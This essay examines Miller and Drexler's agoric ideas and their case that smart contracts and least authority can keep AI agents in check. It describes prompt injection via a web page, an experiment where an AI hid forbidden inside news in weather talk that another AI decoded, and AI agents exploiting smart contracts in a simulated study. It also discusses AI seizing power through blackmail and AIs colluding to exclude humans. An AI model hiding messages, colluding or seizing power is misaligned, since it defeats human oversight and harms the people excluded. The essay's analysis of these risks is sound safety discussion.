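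An agreement can harm people who aren't party to it. A factory and its customer can both be happy with a contract that fills the neighbours' homes with smoke. One response is to create new kinds of property, such as the pollution credits mentioned in *Gaming the Future*, which give their owner the right to emit a certain amount of pollution. Software can record and trade the credits, but somebody still has to decide how many to create and who gets them first, and stop a factory that pollutes without any.

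Much of criminal law concerns people who have no agreement with each other. The victim of an assault, for example, never negotiated with the attacker and has nothing of the attacker's in escrow. The authors accept that people will still rely on the legal system for protection against violence, even if software provides a perfect set of rules for cooperation.

### Fences and property law

The online version of *Gaming the Future*, which Duettmann updated, rejects two extreme views. One is "legal absolutism", the belief that government-enforced law will always prevail over technology, which the book compares to legislating that pi equals 3. The other is "code absolutism", the belief that code will displace all human law. The book calls this unrealistic because programmers and computers are in places that governments control.

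To explain their own position, they imagine a world that has property rights but no fences. Landowners keep records of their boundaries, hire guards and take trespassers to court. Then somebody invents the fence. Some people wrongly insist that fences are illegitimate, and others wrongly claim that property law no longer matters. A fence is often cheaper than a guard or a lawsuit, but people can climb over it. The authors expect smart contracts to replace some uses of law in the same way and leave others to the courts.

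The comparison is good, and it shows a little more need for law than the authors say. Putting up a fence doesn't settle where the boundary is or whether a neighbour has a right to cross the field. The fence's owner also relies on the law to deter people from cutting it down.

This position is narrower than both the 1997 slogan and Miller and Stiegler's earlier prediction. They expected trade beyond the reach of any government to grow in poor countries until rich ones had to legalise dealings with it, after which "the dam will have burst". The book instead predicts that law and software will keep adapting to each other, with neither becoming dominant. Miller didn't need to change his designs to fit this view, because AMIX had combined automatic payment with human arbitrators years before his talk.

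## How did the argument come to cover AI agents?

Miller and Drexler began their agoric papers in 1983 and published them in 1988, nine years before the talk about law. Many of the traders they described were programs that owned property and traded with one another.

### Programs as owners

In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the central paper, Miller and Drexler proposed that the owners of processor time and storage should charge the objects that use them. Each object would pass its costs on to whoever it served, and could add a royalty. They called such systems "agoric," from the Greek *agora*, a meeting place and market. A translation program, for example, might rent a computer for two cents, pay another program one cent to look up technical terms, and charge the reader four. If the rent rose to five cents, the program would have to raise its price or turn the job down, freeing the computer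 for someone who valued it more.

People and programs would trade in the same market, which Miller and Drexler hoped would also advance AI. In a companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), they compared markets, biological ecosystems and an AI program called EURISKO as ways to produce systems more competent than any people could design directly.

*Markets and Computation* already contained the core of the 1997 argument. Miller and Drexler wrote that the rules of a computer system can be "genuine constraints", whereas human law can only punish people for breaking its rules.

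They gave programs property for practical reasons, and saw no moral case for protecting the freedom or dignity of simple programs. They worried that programs might be too simple to trade at all, so they looked for guidance to laboratory markets in which people had traded abstract tokens using only bids and acceptances. Miller's later work deals with the opposite problem, that programs may be much cleverer than the people they trade with.

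### Boundaries and motives

Suppose Alice gives an AI assistant a reference to a purse containing $50 and asks it to buy a train ticket. The purse rejects any payment above its balance, whether a person or a program requests it. If the assistant can reach only the purse, Alice can lose at most $50, even if the assistant has a bug or follows an instruction that a swindler has hidden in a web page.

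Courts depend much more on the defendant being human. A fine deters people who want to keep their money, and prison deters people who value their freedom, but neither has an obvious equivalent for a program that somebody can copy in seconds. In *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, Miller and his co-authors add that shame restrains people and that their emotions tend to give them away when they lie. They expect that building similar inner restraints into AI will be difficult. This makes prevention more valuable for AI than for people.

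Miller and his co-authors conclude in the chapter that if future intelligences can pursue their goals only through voluntary cooperation, "we need not worry about their goal structure". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would want to continue existing and to acquire resources. They reply that these drives are harmless in an AI that has to earn whatever it acquires.

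That conclusion holds only if its condition is met, and the purse example shows one gap. The limit stops the assistant from spending $51, but not from sending all $50 to the swindler. The chapter acknowledges this problem and recommends combining restrictions with other precautions, such as choosing the agent carefully, inspecting its workings, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results.

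Even a narrow permission can let through more than intended. The chapter describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. Asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI wrote about clouds on the horizon. The answer was cryptic to human readers, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning and based its investment advice on it. The shopkeeper could keep her sales figures private by giving the add-on no network access, but an adviser can't be cut off in the same way because its job is to talk.

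### Why better computers don't rescue central planning

In the Agoric interview, Aggarwal raised with Miller the possibility that a market of separate owners might seem unnecessary if AI becomes good enough at planning. Aggarwal mentioned a report that Google had used DeepMind's AI to cut the cost of cooling its data centres by 40 per cent.

Miller answered with a debate from the 1940s and 1950s, in which Hayek and his fellow economist Ludwig von Mises argued that no planner could gather the knowledge needed to run an economy. Advocates of planning replied that computers would soon make this possible. Miller says they were comparing a planner who had computers with a market that didn't. Businesses got computers too, which made the economy harder to plan. He expects AI to have the same effect, because more sophisticated participants hold more knowledge that they can't put into words for a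 planner.

He thought the cooling system was a special case because Google had been planning "so badly that even a central planner could do better", though he admitted that he didn't know the system's details. Programmers had not traditionally written their programs to make decisions about temperature and power, so there was no local planning for a central system to displace.

This is a good argument against expecting an AI planner to outperform a world full of other AIs, but it assumes that the technology spreads. Miller acknowledged the exception when he asked whether the planner had "special technology ahead of all of the agents" it controlled. An AI far ahead of everyone else would have that advantage, and it could take power even if it planned poorly.

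Such a ruler would not have to plan centrally, either. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, a response to *Gaming the Future*, the blogger Peter McCluskey (2022) points out that a company can give its employees a common goal by paying them in shares, and then trust them to decide how to pursue it. An AI with one overriding goal could likewise use many competing strategies.

### Institutions as superintelligences

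Miller says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped provoke him into starting the work that led to *Gaming the Future*. He described his reaction in a 2024 conversation, Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025). Miller is a senior fellow at the institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies. As he retells Bostrom's book, with some admitted exaggeration, the first superintelligent AI takes permanent control of the world (such an AI is usually called a "singleton"), so philosophers must work out how to give it the right goals. Miller found this "a very totalitarian view of the future".

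He did share Bostrom's expectation that people would have to live with powerful minds very different from their own. He thinks they already do, because governments and companies are superintelligences of a kind. For most of history, he says, large institutions were tools of terrible oppression. Over the last few hundred years, people have learned to divide power and make the parts work together under rules, through inventions such as democracy, the separation of powers, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. He and Drexler wanted to add smart contracts to that list.

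He makes a similar case in the Foresight Institute podcast talk *Paperclips and Pyramids*. The paperclips refer to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. According to Foresight's summary, Miller considers this scenario a misconception about the risks of advanced AI. He thinks the more pressing danger is that one entity gains unchecked power. He adds that dispersing power is not enough unless institutions also structure it well, as the separation of powers does.

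*Welcome New Players* takes James Madison, one of the designers of the US Constitution, as its model. Madison assumed that neither citizens nor officials would be angels, so he wanted institutions that would restrain each other. Miller and his co-authors also see least authority in the Constitution, since it gave officials only the powers their jobs required. This design was slower and less efficient than a unified government, but its main purpose was to avoid tyranny.

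The equivalent for AI is many systems with different designs and goals. In the 2024 conversation, Miller said each should be "a minority player in a world mostly populated by other such architectures". An AI in that position can't just impose its will, so it has a reason to look for deals that also help others.

The chapter adds that a race to build a singleton would be dangerous even if nobody won it. A country that expected a rival to gain control of the world would have a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. It might do so even if such an AI were impossible to build, as long as its leaders believed it was possible.

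In 2025 Miller debated these questions for four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans building superintelligent AI. Miller argued that such a pause would make a singleton more likely, according to Foresight's description of the debate in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*. A ban could have that effect if it stopped everyone except whoever evaded it.

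Miller's alternative works only if software boundaries withstand very capable attackers, power stays dispersed among the AIs, and people keep something useful to the AIs.

### Can the boundaries hold?

In a talk that Foresight summarises as *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems*, Miller warned that the infrastructure people use to cooperate has extremely bad security. He said the work needed to exploit the flaws had limited attackers, but AI was already changing that.

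Winnie Xiao, Cole Killian and colleagues measured the change in late 2025, in a project run by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. They collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they gave an AI agent the contract's code, programming tools and a private copy of the blockchain from before the attack, so no real money was at risk. The agent had an hour to write a program that exploited the contract for a profit.

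Ten AI models together exploited 207 of the contracts, just over half. Some of those attacks could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the data ended. The models broke 19 of these, about 56 per cent, and took $4.6 million in simulated funds. A year earlier, the figures had been 2 per cent and $5,000. The dollar total is less reliable than the success rate, because two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money.

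The researchers then tried two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and the attacks they wrote were worth $3,694 in total. Checking every contract with the cheaper model cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. That left a profit of about $200, but the researchers expected costs to keep falling. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

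One flaw was in a function meant to calculate a user's reward. Its programmers had forgotten to mark it read-only, so every call also credited the caller with extra tokens. An agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens. The shopkeeper avoided this kind of mistake by giving her add-on a go-between that could only report totals. Object capabilities make that precaution easy, but a programmer can still fail to take it.

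These tests confirm Miller's warning about ordinary software. They don't refute his claim that people can build secure systems, because the agents attacked contracts with mistakes in them. The researchers also left out attacks that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. Developers can use the same agents to look for flaws before they publish a contract and attackers can reach it. That helps only those who check, and the researchers couldn't find a way to contact the developer of one flawed contract.

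Miller's main evidence that defenders can win is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs separate and controls what each can reach. Its developers proved mathematically that the code is correct, which took far more effort than writing it. "As far as we know, it has no flaws," Miller said in 2024. If a proof rules out a type of error, even a more intelligent attacker can't find an error of that type, whereas a test shows only that one particular attacker failed.

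A proof still relies on assumptions about the machine. Miller and Yudkowsky's debate covered seL4 and Rowhammer, an attack that accesses one part of a memory chip so often that data in a neighbouring part changes. A program could use Rowhammer to alter data it has no reference to, even if the software has no errors.

People can also give attackers access or power that the attackers couldn't get on their own. Users of a secure system need to understand the actions they approve, which Miller calls "an alignment problem in the small." Foresight's Norm Hardy Prize rewards work on this problem. *Welcome New Players* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on ways an AI might seize power, including blackmailing world leaders and promising them future power. Secure software would make it harder for an AI to take over computers, but it wouldn't stop a leader from accepting the AI's offer.

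### Could AIs unite against people?

Rules protect the weak only while no party or coalition can break or bypass them. McCluskey's response to *Gaming the Future* focuses on coalitions. He notes that the Constitution's checks work because politicians have a limited ability to collude, but AIs may be much better at it.

People negotiate in words and can't inspect each other's thoughts. McCluskey expects AIs to exchange richer representations of what they mean, and perhaps to read each other's code. Yudkowsky worries that powerful AIs could agree on how to divide the future and then act as a single group. Even if they dealt with each other voluntarily, with every check and balance in place, they could still govern everyone else unchecked.

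McCluskey illustrates this with cats, which have been remarkably successful at getting people to feed them, pet them and pay their vet bills. But people also agree among themselves that cats should be spayed, and cats can't join that discussion. A kindergarten class that wants more cookies has a similar problem, because teachers and school boards can organise in ways that children can't.

His view is somewhere between Yudkowsky's and the book's, and he can't tell which is closer to the truth. An AI might deceive others about what code it is running, which would make agreements harder. He also doubts that AIs of roughly human ability would be good at this kind of cooperation, since evolution selected people for understanding one another and developers may not select AIs for it. That could give people more time, but he doesn't know what they would do with it.

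The current online text of *Welcome New Players* contains a similar warning. Miller and his co-authors cite research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to inspect each other's code might cooperate where people normally wouldn't. They hope this will make new institutions possible, but warn of AIs "out-cooperating humans through their enhanced ability to make binding commitments".

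This danger is awkward for Miller, because smart contracts let parties that don't trust each other make binding commitments. Two AIs that wanted to divide up a third party's property could put their own assets in escrow to guarantee that neither backed out. The host would run that contract just as it runs Alice and Bob's.

The comparison with human institutions also has a weakness. A government or company consists of people, who can leak secrets, refuse orders or leave. Madison's checks could rely on people doing so, but a coalition of AIs might not need any human members.

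McCluskey finds Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion more promising. They restrict what each AI knows and remembers. Developers would have several different systems compete to answer a question, and other systems criticise the answers. They would give each system only the information its task requires, and use fixed copies that keep no memory of earlier tasks. This is close to applying least authority to knowledge. McCluskey thinks the extra burden is manageable, but that ordinary developers won't take it on unless they worry about collusion. He gives the approach a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

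Miller and Yudkowsky spent about half an hour of their debate on coalitions, the exclusion of humans from them, and negotiating leverage.

### What would people have to offer?

Even if the boundaries hold and no coalition forms, AIs might become better than people at every kind of work. *Welcome New Players* answers this concern with the economic principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, even someone who excels at everything can gain by specialising and trading for the rest.

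The principle is correct, but it guarantees very little. Imagine an AI that can produce either 100 reports or 50 designs in an hour, and a woman who can produce either one report or a tenth of a design. If she writes a report for the AI, it can use the time saved to make half a design, so both can gain from the trade. But the AI could have written the report itself in 36 seconds, so it will never pay her more for an hour's work than 36 seconds of its own time is worth.

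She may not be able to live on that. She would be much better off if she owned land, shares or computers that AIs had a use for, so secure property matters more to her than the ability to work. Miller and his co-authors also suggest that people could strengthen their position by using AI assistants or enhancing their own minds and bodies.

Reputation may give people less leverage than it does now. The chapter describes refusing to hire people who have broken contracts as a powerful way to enforce agreements. McCluskey replies that people today rarely worry about being rejected by hunter-gatherers, and that AIs may come to worry as little about being rejected by human employers.

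Miller's closest human parallel is the Amish, who live by their own rules inside a much more powerful society. They have negotiated lower medical fees because doctors can rely on them not to sue. They are thriving in North America, but they couldn't keep their culture going in Europe, so he considers their position fairly tenuous.

"Voluntary" is also hard to define. Some Amish communities object to bright colours on their buggies, while governments want them to display orange safety triangles. Whether that requirement violates voluntary cooperation seems to depend on who owns the road. The disagreement comes before any contract, so a program can't settle it by enforcing one.

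McCluskey raises the same difficulty about the heat computers give off. A large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth to the point of restricting biological life. In 1988 Miller and Drexler had written that one advantage of markets inside computers is that activities there need not cause pollution or affect anyone who hasn't consented. That is true of the objects in a program, but the machines that run the program still heat the planet people live on.
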